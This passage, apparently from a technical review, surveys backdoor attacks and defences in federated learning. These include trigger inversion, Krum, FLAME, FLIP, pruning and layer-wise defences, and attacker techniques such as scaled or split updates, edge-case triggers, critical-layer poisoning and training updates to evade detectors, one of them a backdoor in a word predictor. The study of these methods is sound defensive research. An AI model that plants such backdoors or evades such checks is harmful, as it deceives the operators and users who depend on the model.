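They also applied Neural Cleanse to 30 backdoored CIFAR-10 models trained by federated learning. Four of the 100 participants were malicious and sent unscaled updates whenever the server selected them during a 200-round attack. The trigger was four short bars, either close together or in the four corners of the image. In half the models, each attacker trained on all four bars, and in the other half, each trained on a different bar. The defender used 100 clean images to reconstruct a trigger and then retrained the model against it for five passes.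 The table gives the average attack success rate of the full trigger before and after retraining.

| Network and position of the bars | Attackers trained on all four bars | Each attacker trained on one bar |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | 87.0% → 20.9% | 86.4% → 11.7% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | 85.7% → 35.4% | 92.7% → 58.4% |
| VGG-11, close together | 81.1% → 27.7% | 75.4% → 19.0% |

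The repair also lowered main-task accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 percentage points. Retraining worked better in the original Neural Cleanse experiments, but those defenders usually had a tenth of the training set, which would be 5,000 images for CIFAR-10.

These results are good evidence that trigger inversion can find something useful in a federated model, because retraining against an irrelevant patch would probably not have weakened the backdoor so much. They are weaker evidence that it can detect a backdoor. The reconstructed triggers worked on 99% of images in all 30 models, but the search can find triggers that work this well for clean labels too, and the experiment included no clean models to test for false alarms. The attackers also did not use model replacement, which gives an attacker closer control over the final weights and might make the search harder.

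A real federated server usually has no clean data, and public data may be a poor substitute because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues note, the purpose of federated learning is to use private data that differ from what is publicly available. MNTD has the same problem. It could also give wrong results if its example networks differ from a model averaged over many participants in ways unrelated to backdoors.

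The server would also have to repeat the inspection, because the global model changes every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that common tasks converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds, after which training may continue for as long as people use the model. Inspecting every hundredth model would take less computation, but a backdoor could then work for up to 99 rounds before the next inspection.

If the server finds a backdoor, it can go back to an earlier global model, but it doesn't know who was responsible. If it has kept the individual updates, it could recompute the average, leaving out one participant at a time, and see when the backdoor disappears. That would take ten extra inspections in the CIFAR-10 setting and 100 in the word-prediction setting. It would fail if two attackers had each inserted the whole backdoor, because removing one attacker's update would leave the other's in place.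 Under secure aggregation, the server could narrow the suspects no further than the participants in that round.

### Ten labels or 50,000

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on a face recogniser. At that speed, searching all ten labels of a CIFAR-10 model would take about two and a half minutes, and searching all 50,000 labels of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor would take more than eight days. The time per label would be different on a word predictor, but there would still be 5,000 times as many labels to search. Even the CIFAR-10 search, repeated every round for 10,000 rounds, would take about 17 days of computing.

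Even with a faster search, the outlier test would flag about 1,100 of 50,000 clean labels by chance if patch sizes were normally distributed. K-Arm's method of ruling out labels in advance may not help, because it relies on the target label scoring fairly high on clean inputs. An attacker who wants the model to predict "delicious" only after one sentence opening has no need to make that word more likely elsewhere.

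Suspicious results are also hard to define for a next-word predictor. A good model should predict "America" after "the United States of", whatever came earlier in the text. A search for short phrases that force one output would find this phrase and thousands of others that the model should have learned. A backdoor that makes the model predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" would look no more suspicious. A defender could recognise it only by knowing that people don't usually write this, and the evidence for that is in the participants' private text.

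The second argument of Bagdasaryan and colleagues is therefore convincing for their word predictor, but out of date as a general claim about detectors. Trigger inversion now works on some image-filter triggers and some text classifiers, though these classifiers have very few labels. For a ten-class image model with a patch trigger, neither the number of labels nor the type of trigger prevents the server from using Neural Cleanse. A semantic trigger such as green cars would still be a problem.

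### Attackers who know the detector

Bagdasaryan and colleagues cite other researchers' work for the claim that attackers can evade detectors applied to finished models. Their own experiments tested evasion of defences that compare, limit or check participants' updates, not Neural Cleanse or STRIP. Later results vary by detector. Attackers evaded the basic version of MNTD with almost no loss of accuracy. Attempts to evade K-Arm only partly succeeded, and they reduced accuracy so much that a server with even a small test set would notice.

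Inspecting the global model also makes evasion less predictable for the attacker. Someone who sells a finished model can check the exact weights the buyer will inspect, but a malicious participant must submit an update without seeing the others in that round, which also change the model before the server inspects it. Near convergence the other updates change the model only slightly, so this uncertainty is a minor obstacle to a single-shot replacement. It could matter more for an attack that builds up over many rounds.

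### Letting participants search for triggers

Participants have plenty of the clean data that the server lacks, so *FLIP* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) has honest participants run trigger inversion themselves. Each one receives the global model, searches for patches that change the model's predictions on local images, and adds those patches to the images while keeping the correct labels. The participant then trains on both the altered and unaltered images and sends the update to the server. Averaging the honest updates weakens the model's response to the patches, while malicious updates counteract this effect.

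Searching every pair of labels would take too long on a participant's device, so FLIP starts with one search per target label and uses the changes in loss to estimate how hard it is to turn each class into every other class. Each participant stores these estimates and searches the most promising pairs in later rounds. If the participant has more than five images of both classes in a pair, FLIP searches in both directions. Otherwise it searches only from the class with enough images, since a participant with non-i.i.d. data may have no examples of the other.

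FLIP works without determining whether the model contains a backdoor or whose update is malicious. The server only averages updates, so the method should be compatible with secure aggregation. Zhang and colleagues tested it with ten participants per round, four of them malicious. Against a single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, FLIP cut the attack success rate from 80.5% to 7.8%, but seven of the nine other defences they tested cut it further. A continuous attack, in which the malicious participants took part in every round after the model had converged, was a harder test. The table compares FLIP with Krum, which selects the one submitted model closest to its neighbours instead of averaging. Each cell gives main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate.

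| Dataset | No defence | Krum | FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.7% / 100.0% | 97.6% / 0.1% | 96.6% / 1.9% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 80.4% / 100.0% | 73.2% / 20.0% | 73.0% / 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% / 84.7% | 40.3% / 18.8% | 71.3% / 22.9% |

Zhang and colleagues write that all existing defences failed against the continuous attack, but Krum did better than FLIP on digits and about as well on clothing. FLIP's clear advantage was on CIFAR-10, where Krum made the model nearly useless. Part of FLIP's protection in the continuous tests came from rejecting any input for which the final model's confidence was below 30% or 40%, depending on the dataset.

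FLIP also comes with a mathematical guarantee, though a limited one. The proof covers one honest and one malicious participant and a model with a single layer, whose scores for an input $x$ are $xW$. If the defence changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the loss for the attacker's target label $y$ changes from $\ell$ to $\ell'$, where

$$\min_t\,(x\Delta W)_t-(x\Delta W)_y\;\le\;\ell'-\ell\;\le\;\max_t\,(x\Delta W)_t-(x\Delta W)_y$$

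A higher loss on triggered inputs means the model is less confident in the attacker's answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the lower bound is at least zero if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one. But the bound can never be above zero, because the minimum is over a set of labels that includes $y$. So the theorem guarantees that the defence won't make the backdoor stronger, but not that it will reduce the attack success rate by any particular amount. Participants also can't check whether their reconstructed trigger is close enough, since they don't know the real one.

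In an experiment that matched these assumptions, the success rate of the continuous attack fell from 63.8% to 4.9%. Zhang and colleagues also report that FLIP still worked in most cases against attackers who knew about it. All these tests used patches as triggers, and Zhang and colleagues leave filters and other kinds of trigger to future work.

### Pruning by vote

Wu and colleagues also use participants' data, but only after training has finished. They adapt fine-pruning, a defence that removes neurons inactive on clean inputs because some of them may respond only to the trigger. Each participant runs the global model on their own data and ranks the neurons in the last convolutional layer by average activity. The server averages the rankings and removes the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy on a small test set drops too far. If the server has no test set, participants can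 measure accuracy instead.

A malicious participant can lie about the ranking to protect the backdoor. With 50 neurons and ten participants, one false ranking can move a neuron by almost five places in the average ranking. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried a majority vote, in which each participant marks every neuron "keep" or "remove", so one liar can change at most one of the ten votes on each neuron.

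They tested both versions on handwritten digits, with one attacker among ten participants who all took part in every round. The attacker scaled up the malicious update and used small pixel patterns to make the model misread one digit as another. Pruning reduced the attack success rate below 10% for only 5 of 18 pairs of digits with ranking, and 7 of 18 with voting. Ranking cut the rate to 0.1% when the attacker wanted a 9 read as a 2, but the rate stayed at 100% when the target was 0. Some neurons evidently served both the backdoor and ordinary digits, so the server could not remove them without losing too much accuracy.

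Wu and colleagues added a second step, which sets a weight to zero if it lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from its layer's mean. They reasoned that a backdoor supported by only a few neurons needs extreme weights to outweigh the many that support the correct answer. In a very small network, this step alone reduced the average attack success rate from over 99% to 3.2%. In a larger one, it had no effect without pruning, perhaps because the backdoor was spread over many neurons with ordinary weights.

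The two steps worked much better together. On Fashion-MNIST, they reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 1.9% but lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Adding a few rounds of federated training before the second step reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points but left the success rate at 6.4%. Results varied between individual backdoors. On handwritten digits, an attack that made the model classify 3s as 9s still succeeded 26.3% of the time after the full procedure.

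Pruning inactive neurons was even less effective on the larger networks that Lian and colleagues tested. They identified inactive neurons with 100 clean images instead of participants' votes, and after pruning they used ordinary retraining instead of removing extreme weights. For the ResNet-18 models with the trigger's bars close together, the attack success rate fell only from 87.0% to 85.6% when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. An attacker who expected a defender to remove extreme weights as well as prune neurons could add a penalty for such weights to the training loss, which would spread the backdoor over more neurons from the start.

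## Can the server find the malicious update by comparing updates with each other?

A server that sees individual updates can compare them without running the models, using clean data, or guessing what kind of trigger the attacker used. The comparison works if the malicious update differs from the honest ones more than they differ from each other. A scaled update usually does, because scaling makes it much larger. But an attacker who knows how the server compares updates can often make a backdoored update look more typical than an honest one. A strict comparison also discards updates from participants whose data are unusual.

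### Distance

Krum replaces averaging with a choice of one model. The server measures the distance between every pair of submitted models and gives each model a score:

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\|L_i-L_j\|$$

Here $N_i$ contains the $m-f-2$ models closest to $L_i$, where $m$ is the number of models submitted in the round and $f$ is the number of malicious models the server wants to tolerate. Some versions square the distances. The model with the lowest score becomes the next global model, whereas Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring models.

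Suppose five participants submit models and the server wants to tolerate one attacker, so each model's score is the sum of its two smallest distances to the other models. The table shows a single weight, which the attacker wants to raise by 0.03. In one case they multiply this change by 100, as in model replacement, and in the other they submit it unscaled.

| Participant's change to the weight | Score if the attacker submits 3.00 | Score if the attacker submits 0.03 |
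|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Honest, 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Honest, 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Honest, 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Attacker | 5.89 | 0.02 |

Krum easily rejects the scaled update but selects the unscaled one. Because Krum doesn't average updates, the attacker's model then becomes the global model without any scaling. If the server used Multi-Krum and kept the best four updates, it would keep the attacker's unscaled update and discard the honest update of 0.07.

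Real updates have millions of entries, which makes a malicious one easier to hide. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, the honest updates were almost at right angles to each other. If each has length 1, any two honest models are $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ apart. A backdoored model that has moved only 0.2 from the global model, at right angles to all of them, is $\sqrt{1+0.04}\approx1.02$ from each honest model, which is closer than the honest models are to one another.

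Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum, which selects one participant's model as the new global model, with 1,000 participants in a single round. The attacker trained a backdoored model close to the current global model and submitted it from every device they controlled. Krum was very likely to select it even when those devices were a tiny fraction of the total. The researchers expect Multi-Krum to be similarly vulnerable, although an attacker who wants to replace the whole global model would have to scale the update, because Multi-Krum averages several models. The researchers also object that Krum publishes the selected participant's model, from which others could partly reconstruct that person's data.

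The server could instead take the median of the submitted values for each weight. In the example, the median is 0.04 if the attacker submits 3.00 and 0.03 if they submit 0.03, so scaling gains them little. But the median discards much of what participants learn. With no attacker present, the word predictor reached 16.2% main-task accuracy with the median and 19.3% with averaging. One likely reason is that most participants never type a given rare word, so the median change to its weights is zero, even if the few people who use the word submit large changes.

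### Clusters, copies and directions

Auror groups participants' updates over several rounds using $k$-means, the algorithm that activation clustering applies to training examples, and discards the outliers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this assumes the attacker poisons every round, but a backdoor can last for many rounds after one submission. Auror's evaluation also did not measure how much accuracy the model loses when the outliers come from honest participants with unusual data.

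FLAME, a later defence, groups updates by density, so it can exclude isolated ones without fixing the number of groups in advance. It then clips long updates and adds random noise to limit the effect of any malicious updates that remain.

FoolsGold penalises updates that are too similar to each other. Devices controlled by one attacker all train towards the same backdoor, so their updates may point in more similar directions than those of honest participants, who have different data. FoolsGold measures this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. An attacker who submits only one update can avoid the penalty because there is no other malicious update for it to match, and scaling the update does not change its cosine similarity to the others.

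AlignIns also examines direction, but looks for updates that differ from the rest. It checks an update's overall direction and its signs, meaning which weights it raises and which it lowers.

*FedSurrogate*, which presents a rival defence, tested these last three methods on CIFAR-10. Four of the 20 participants were malicious, everyone took part in all 100 rounds, and the trigger was a small red square. The table gives the results for i.i.d. data and for data divided with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

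| Defence | Attack success, i.i.d. | Attack success, non-i.i.d. | Malicious participants flagged, non-i.i.d. | Honest participants flagged, non-i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.8% | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 0.3% | 70.4% | 62.0% | 42.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 87.8% | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| FLAME | 0.8% | 1.9% | 99.8% | 31.9% |

All three defences stopped the backdoor when participants had similar data. When the data differed, FoolsGold and AlignIns mostly failed, and AlignIns flagged honest participants more often than malicious ones. The dataset also matters, since AlignIns limited the same attack to a 0.2% success rate on non-i.i.d. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

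FLAME still stopped the backdoor, but it discarded about five of the 16 honest participants in every round, and main-task accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 90.3% without a defence. Its false-positive rate was close to 32% on all four datasets in the study, so it accepted about 11 of the 20 participants each time, a bare majority. The rate therefore probably depends more on how FLAME chooses its cluster than on how unusual the honest updates looked.

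### Training a model to pass the comparison

None of the attackers in those tests adapted to the defence. In the constrain-and-scale method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker adapts by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary loss on a mixture of clean and backdoored examples. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$, measures how anomalous the model would look to the server, for instance by its distance from the global model. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attacker ignores the detector, and lower values put more weight on evading it. Training starts from the global model and can stop once the backdoor works well enough. The attacker then scales up the result and submits it.

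The researchers tested this attack against a server that compares each submitted model's direction with the global model's. Scaling makes a malicious model stand out in this comparison, so the attacker set $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}=1-\cos(L,G)$, which penalises a model for pointing away from the global one. The submitted model stayed very similar to the global model, and the backdoor was more accurate than with simpler scaling.

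If the server checks only the length of an update, the attacker can train without any penalty and limit the scaling afterwards. This is called train-and-scale. For a server that accepts updates up to length $S$, the largest scaling factor is

$$\gamma=\frac{S}{\|X-G\|}$$

If the backdoored model is at a distance of 1 from the global model and the server allows a distance of up to 20, the attacker can scale the update by 20. Train-and-scale works better than constrain-and-scale against this kind of check, because unrestricted training strengthens the weights that matter most to the backdoor.

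The server may keep the limit $S$ secret, but the attacker can estimate it. They can send longer and longer updates from one device until the server bans it, or train several models on innocent data and measure how long honest updates tend to be. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used word-prediction examples with common inputs and rare outputs to obtain an estimate that would exclude only the longest 5% of honest updates. A server could hardly set a much lower limit without losing many honest participants.

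The wording of the backdoor sentence also affects the update's length. With a scaling factor of 80, teaching the model to predict "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is" took an update of length 53.3. Changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" cut this to 26.7, and changing "delicious" to the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. An attacker who cares more about the restaurant than the wording can therefore pick a sentence that needs a shorter update, which is easier to hide.

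### Sharing the work among colluders

An attacker with several devices in a round can also divide the scaled update among them. In the example above, full replacement needs an update of length 100, and the server accepts a length of at most 20. Five colluding participants can each send a fifth, and the server adds the pieces together. In the word-prediction experiments, five malicious participants out of 100 reached 50% backdoor accuracy while the lengths of their updates looked normal. The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 with one or two malicious participants in a round, after the attacker reduced the initial learning rate to 0.0001 to keep the model close to the global one.

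FoolsGold would easily spot five identical pieces. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, its designers already recognised that an attacker could avoid this by splitting the update into pieces at right angles to each other. But those pieces must be longer. By Pythagoras' theorem, five equal pieces at right angles that add up to a vector of length 100 must each have length $100/\sqrt{5}\approx45$, whereas identical pieces need only 20. Keeping the perpendicular pieces down to 20 would take 25 colluders. A server that checks both length and similarity is therefore considerably harder to fool than one that checks only one of them, at least for an attacker who wants full replacement in one round.

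Splitting an update is different from splitting a trigger, where each malicious participant trains on only one part of the trigger. A split-trigger attack also uses more attackers than an attack by a single participant, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of splitting the trigger.

Splitting the trigger has no consistent advantage when the number of attackers stays the same. When Lian and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with four attackers, splitting raised the attack's average success rate by seven percentage points in one setting and lowered it by up to six in the other two. In the *FedSurrogate* experiments without a defense, also with four attackers, splitting cut the success rate from 99.8% to 46.4% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed it on handwritten digits.

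Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers hide from FLAME, which flagged 99.8% of them on CIFAR-10 whether or not they split it. Splitting may help against other defences. FLShield, which checks submissions using participants' own data, limited the whole-trigger attack to a 0.3% success rate on Fashion-MNIST, but the split version succeeded 93.4% of the time.

### Backdoors for rare inputs

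An attacker can also choose a backdoor that honest training is unlikely to disturb. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) proposed edge-case backdoors, whose triggers are valid inputs that hardly ever occur in the training or test data. Formally, every input $x$ in the attacker's edge-case set has probability $P_X(x)\le p$ for some small $p > 0$. The set excludes inputs with zero probability because a defender can more easily recognise inputs that do not belong to the task at all.

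One of their semantic backdoors made a CIFAR-10 classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours. The researchers downloaded 245 photographs of these planes, kept 49 for testing, and rotated the rest to make 784 training images. Others made a digit classifier read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and a sentiment classifier mark favourable tweets about the Greek director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

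To check that an input is rare enough, the attacker can run ordinary examples through a trained network and record the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The attacker then fits a probability distribution with one cluster per class to these outputs and calculates how likely the candidate's output is under that distribution. The Swedish digits were much less likely than ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the attack. In the simplest, the attacker poisons a participant's data and otherwise trains normally. The data should mix edge-case and ordinary examples, because too few edge cases make the backdoor weak, and using only edge cases tends to produce a conspicuously large update.

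In the second version, the attacker also controls the training procedure and confines the model to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the global model. Whenever training takes the model $w$ outside the ball, the attacker pulls it back to the surface:

$$w\leftarrow G+\delta\,\frac{w-G}{\|w-G\|}$$

This is called projected gradient descent. Training continues after each correction, so it can find a backdoor that works within the limit instead of finding one further away and then shrinking it. Correcting the model every ten steps worked better than correcting it at every step. The third version adds model replacement. The attacker trains within a much smaller ball, with a radius of about 0.1 in the CIFAR-10 experiments, so that the update still passes after scaling.

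The researchers tested the attacks against Krum, Multi-Krum, norm clipping, a small amount of added noise, and RFA, which uses a geometric median (roughly the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted models). In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ten of the 200 participants took part in each round, and the attacker appeared in every tenth round. With a carefully chosen radius, the two versions of the attack that controlled training got past all five defences. A radius suited to norm clipping was too large for Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, so the attacker used a smaller one that shrank as training went on. Krum sometimes made the attack stronger by ignoring the honest updates and accepting the malicious one in full.

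Poisoning data alone was less successful. It gradually inserted the backdoor despite norm clipping and RFA, but it failed against Krum and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 because the resulting updates were too large. On tweets, it got past Multi-Krum but not the stricter Krum. Comparing updates by distance therefore offers some protection against an attacker who cannot control how the participant trains. Such attackers may be common, since somebody might be able to feed bad data to an app without being able to modify it.

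The backdoor depended on honest participants having few correctly labeled examples of the same inputs. When they held half of the edge-case examples, correctly labeled, the attack weakened but was still fairly strong, and it weakened further when they held 90%.

### The cost to honest participants

Wang and colleagues also examined how Krum treats honest participants who have rare data. They divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest participants and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never selected any of the eleven, so it stopped the attack but also kept the model from learning what a Southwest plane looks like from the honest participants. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted the honest participants' updates, but only when several of them appeared in the same round and supported one another.

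In a second experiment, the researchers split CIFAR-10 at random among 90 participants to keep their data similar, then gave one honest participant 588 extra pictures of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled. An attacker poisoned data with Southwest planes for 50 rounds. Krum rejected the updates from both, which kept the backdoor out but left the model poor at recognising WOW planes. Without Krum, the model recognised WOW planes much better but also learned the backdoor.

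The measure of unfairness was the model's accuracy on the worst-served participant's data divided by its accuracy on the best-served participant's. A value of 1 means the model works equally well for everyone. The ratio was lower with Krum than with no defence.

Adding noise had a similar effect. More noise weakened the backdoor and lowered accuracy generally, but accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary CIFAR-10 planes. In the same study, participants with more training examples tended to produce models further from the global model, so a strict limit on distance would also affect honest people who use the app a lot.

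These results support Bagdasaryan and colleagues' argument that a federated server should expect unusual updates and cannot reject them just for being unusual. A participant with mislabelled pictures of a rare plane sends an update that looks much like one from a participant with correctly labelled pictures of the same plane.

### Hiding in a few layers

Comparing whole updates is less effective if the backdoor needs only a small part of the model. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, found that backdoors often need only a small part. In a five-layer network, copying one layer's weights from a backdoored model into a clean one was enough to make the backdoor work in the clean model.

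Their attacker uses the same idea to decide which layers to poison. The attacker first trains a clean model from the global one, then trains it further on poisoned data to get a backdoored model. Next, the attacker replaces one layer of the backdoored model at a time with its clean counterpart and ranks the layers by how much the attack success rate falls. Starting with the layer that caused the largest fall, the attacker copies backdoored layers into the clean model until its attack success rate reaches a chosen fraction of the backdoored model's, and treats the copied layers as backdoor-critical.

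In the remaining layers, the attacker submits the average of the clean models from all the devices they control. In the critical layers, they submit an adjustable mix of the poisoned layer and that clean average. They cannot use constrain-and-scale directly against clustering, because cluster assignments change abruptly and provide no useful gradient for training. Instead, they run a copy of the server's selection procedure on their clean models and the malicious one. If it rejects the malicious model, they poison fewer layers and try again.

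Zhuang and colleagues tested this with 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and selected ten participants per round. The table gives the share of updates each defence accepted for a ResNet-18 classifier on non-i.i.d. CIFAR-10.

| Defence and attack | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, ordinary poisoning | 3.0% | 44.1% |
| Multi-Krum, critical layers only | 93.0% | 34.1% |
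| FLAME, ordinary poisoning | 5.6% | 74.9% |
| FLAME, critical layers only | 93.0% | 59.4% |

Both defences accepted the layer-wise attacker far more often than they accepted honest participants. This is probably because most of the malicious model is an average of clean models, which lies closer to the centre of the group than any one honest model. The average attack success rate was about 90% under either defence, compared with 4% for ordinary poisoning under Multi-Krum.

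The backdoor's success also depended on which layers the attacker poisoned. In another experiment with FLAME, the attacker poisoned the same number of randomly chosen non-critical layers. FLAME accepted 98.5% of these updates, but the backdoor worked only 46.5% of the time on ResNet-18 and 3.4% on VGG-19, another image classifier. Poisoning the critical layers had raised those rates to 89.9% and 83.9%. The critical-layer attack also succeeded about 60% of the time against FLIP, a defense in which honest participants search for triggers themselves.

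Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not pass a strict distance check if it uses a scaling factor as large as 100. It relies instead on the attacker taking part in training repeatedly.

### Comparing layers and keeping a history

Two defences from 2026 respond by looking for the layers where updates disagree. For each layer $\ell$, FedSurrogate calculates the average cosine distance between participants' updates:

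$$d_\ell=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\Delta_i^\ell,\Delta_j^\ell)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of participants and $\Delta_i^\ell$ is the part of participant $i$'s update that changes layer $\ell$. The server takes the five layers with the highest values and groups participants by their updates to those layers alone, so that the millions of unaffected weights in other layers don't obscure the difference. It then provisionally trusts the largest group.

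A second stage corrects mistakes by moving some trusted participants to the suspect group and clearing some suspects, based on a score that accumulates over rounds. The idea is that honest participants with unusual data may look odd in one round but not consistently. The published explanation of the score is confusing because it describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but the procedure clears suspects with low scores and demotes trusted participants with very high ones.

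For each participant it still considers malicious, the server replaces the suspicious layers with those from the most similar trusted participant. It keeps the rest of the update and gives the combined update 30% of the normal weight in the average, so a falsely accused participant still contributes something.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier, FedSurrogate held the attack success rate to 1.6% and flagged 9.1% of honest participants, compared with 31.9% for FLAME. Main-task accuracy was 87.9%, 2.3 percentage points below the undefended model. Against Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest participants rarely change, the attack success rate was 2.1%. The defence worked with up to 35% malicious participants. The success rate rose to 15.3% at 40% malicious participants and 74.9% at 45%, even though honest participants were still the majority.

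In its designers' tests, the defence also held the critical-layer attack and two defence-aware attacks to a success rate of at most 2.6% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One defence-aware attack trained the backdoored update to point in the same direction as a clean update in every layer. The other did the same, then kept only the backdoored layers most similar to the clean ones and used clean layers for the rest. However, the critical-layer attack raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4% and lowered accuracy to 84.7%.

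This is better evidence than most defences have, but neither defence-aware attacker seems to have trained against the whole procedure. *FedSurrogate* reports that the accumulated score caught them, and both optimised direction without including that score in their loss. An attacker using constrain-and-scale would normally add the score to the loss after being caught by it.

FedMAST, the defence presented in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, measures 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change falls in the final layer. It expresses each feature as a distance from the round's median, using the same robust measure of spread as Neural Cleanse. It also scores certain features in pairs:

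$$D_{\text{squeeze}}=\max_{(a,b)}\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the standardised values of the two features. The pairs are chosen so that hiding one feature tends to expose the other. For example, an attacker who keeps the whole update short may have to concentrate the change in a late layer, so FedMAST pairs overall distance with the size of the change in that layer. If each value is 2, neither looks extreme, but the pair scores 2.8.

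FedMAST compares each update with the rest of the round and with a history of accepted updates. It suspects a participant if at least two of three scores are too high. A separate score tracks small changes in the shape of the weight matrices that continue in the same direction each time the participant appears. If the whole round looks suspicious, the server can use a median or keep the old global model, and it does not add that round's updates to the history.

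FedMAST's designers built a defence-aware attack called CovertLayers, which poisons critical layers while limiting the length, direction and concentration of the change. Over 200 rounds, the attack succeeded 1.5% of the time against FedMAST, 32.8% against FLAME, 99.5% against AlignIns and 99.7% against Multi-Krum. FedMAST's main-task accuracy was 92.3%. The attacker knew how FedMAST worked but could not see its thresholds, its history or the current honest updates. This assumption is reasonable for a real server, although attackers can sometimes estimate thresholds by sacrificing a device, as they can with a secret bound on length.

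Both defences also benefit when the same participants return. FedSurrogate's experiments used the same 20 participants in every round, and FedMAST needs a stable pseudonym for each participant to track changes over time. When training a phone keyboard with millions of users, the server may select a given phone only once, leaving no history to compare. An attacker limited to one small update might do little damage, but an attacker with thousands of phones could send each update from a new device.

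## Can the server find it by testing how each submitted model behaves?

A malicious update can look typical as a list of numbers and still produce a model that behaves oddly. A server that sees individual submissions can run each model to check for this. But it doesn't know the trigger, so it needs a test that separates backdoored models from clean ones using inputs that don't contain the trigger.

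### Accuracy on clean data

The simplest test, accuracy auditing, rejects any submitted model that does unusually badly on the main task. It might catch model replacement, because multiplying an update by 100 can damage the submitted model's accuracy. But honest participants often fail it too. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 28 of the 100 honest participants at least once submitted a model that did no better than guessing. None of the 28 failed every time, so the server could not solve the problem by excluding a few consistently bad participants. More lopsided data would cause more failures, and rejecting all of these models would leave the global model with poor accuracy.

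An attacker who splits the update among several devices can also pass the test, because each submission then needs less scaling. In the word-prediction experiments, the models these devices submitted had normal accuracy.

Undoing the scaling before the test would spare honest participants, but it would also recover the attacker's model $X$, which would pass because the attacker trained it to be accurate on clean data.

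### Participants as testers

Overall accuracy can hide changes in particular classes. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) looks for these changes in the new global model, not in the individual submissions. Participants do the testing because they hold the clean data that the server lacks. In each round, the server sends the new model to a random set of participants. Each one measures how often the model misclassifies each class in their own data and compares these error rates with those of recent global models. A participant votes to reject the model if the change is larger than earlier rounds would lead them to expect. The server counts the votes and either accepts the new model or keeps the old one.

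A semantic backdoor may barely affect these error rates directly. Misclassifying every green car in CIFAR-10 would raise the error rate for cars by only about 0.6 percentage points. In the BaFFLe experiments, the validating participants had no images with the backdoor feature, so the method relies on changes in which ordinary images the model gets wrong, a side effect of learning the backdoor.

Andreina and colleagues report that their defence, BaFFLe, achieved detection rates of up to 100% against semantic backdoors inserted by model replacement, with a false-positive rate below 5%. They also tested an attacker who knew about BaFFLe and adjusted the malicious update until it passed its check on the attacker's own data. BaFFLe still detected most of these attacks, probably because the attacker could not predict the model's errors on other people's data.

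BaFFLe works with secure aggregation because nobody has to inspect an individual update. But it cannot identify the attacker, and each false alarm discards the work of everyone in that round. A 5% false-positive rate would discard 500 rounds out of 10,000. Malicious validators can also lie about their results, so the method assumes that most participants in each round are honest. An attacker who inserts a backdoor gradually might also go undetected, since each new model would differ only slightly from the recent ones.

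Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) also use participants' data in *CrowdGuard*, but they test each submitted model separately. They argue that an attacker who keeps a model's answers normal on ordinary inputs still has to change some neurons in its deeper layers. Each validating participant runs the submitted models on their own data, measures how the hidden layers' outputs have changed and repeatedly removes the models that stand out in statistical tests. The server then clusters the participants' reports to limit the influence of dishonest ones.

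Sending everyone's models to other participants would normally be a serious breach of privacy. CrowdGuard therefore runs the tests inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. The server uses one too, so its operator doesn't see the individual models either. Testing 20 models took a participant 29.5 seconds on average. Rieger and colleagues designed the system mainly for organisations such as hospitals, which are likely to have suitable hardware.

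In a wide range of reported tests, CrowdGuard caught every malicious model and accepted every honest one, even with non-i.i.d. data and defence-aware attackers. The method assumes that fewer than half the participants are malicious. The argument about deeper layers also has a weakness. A backdoor has to change the network's response to the trigger, but that change need not be visible on data without the trigger.

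Testing one model at a time is especially prone to false alarms when participants' data differ. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) explains why for decentralised learning, where participants exchange models with their neighbours instead of sending them to a server. If most of someone's pictures are of cats, honest training makes their model more likely to label an image "cat". A neighbour who runs trigger inversion on it may then find a small change that makes the model label many images "cat", and wrongly conclude that it has a backdoor.

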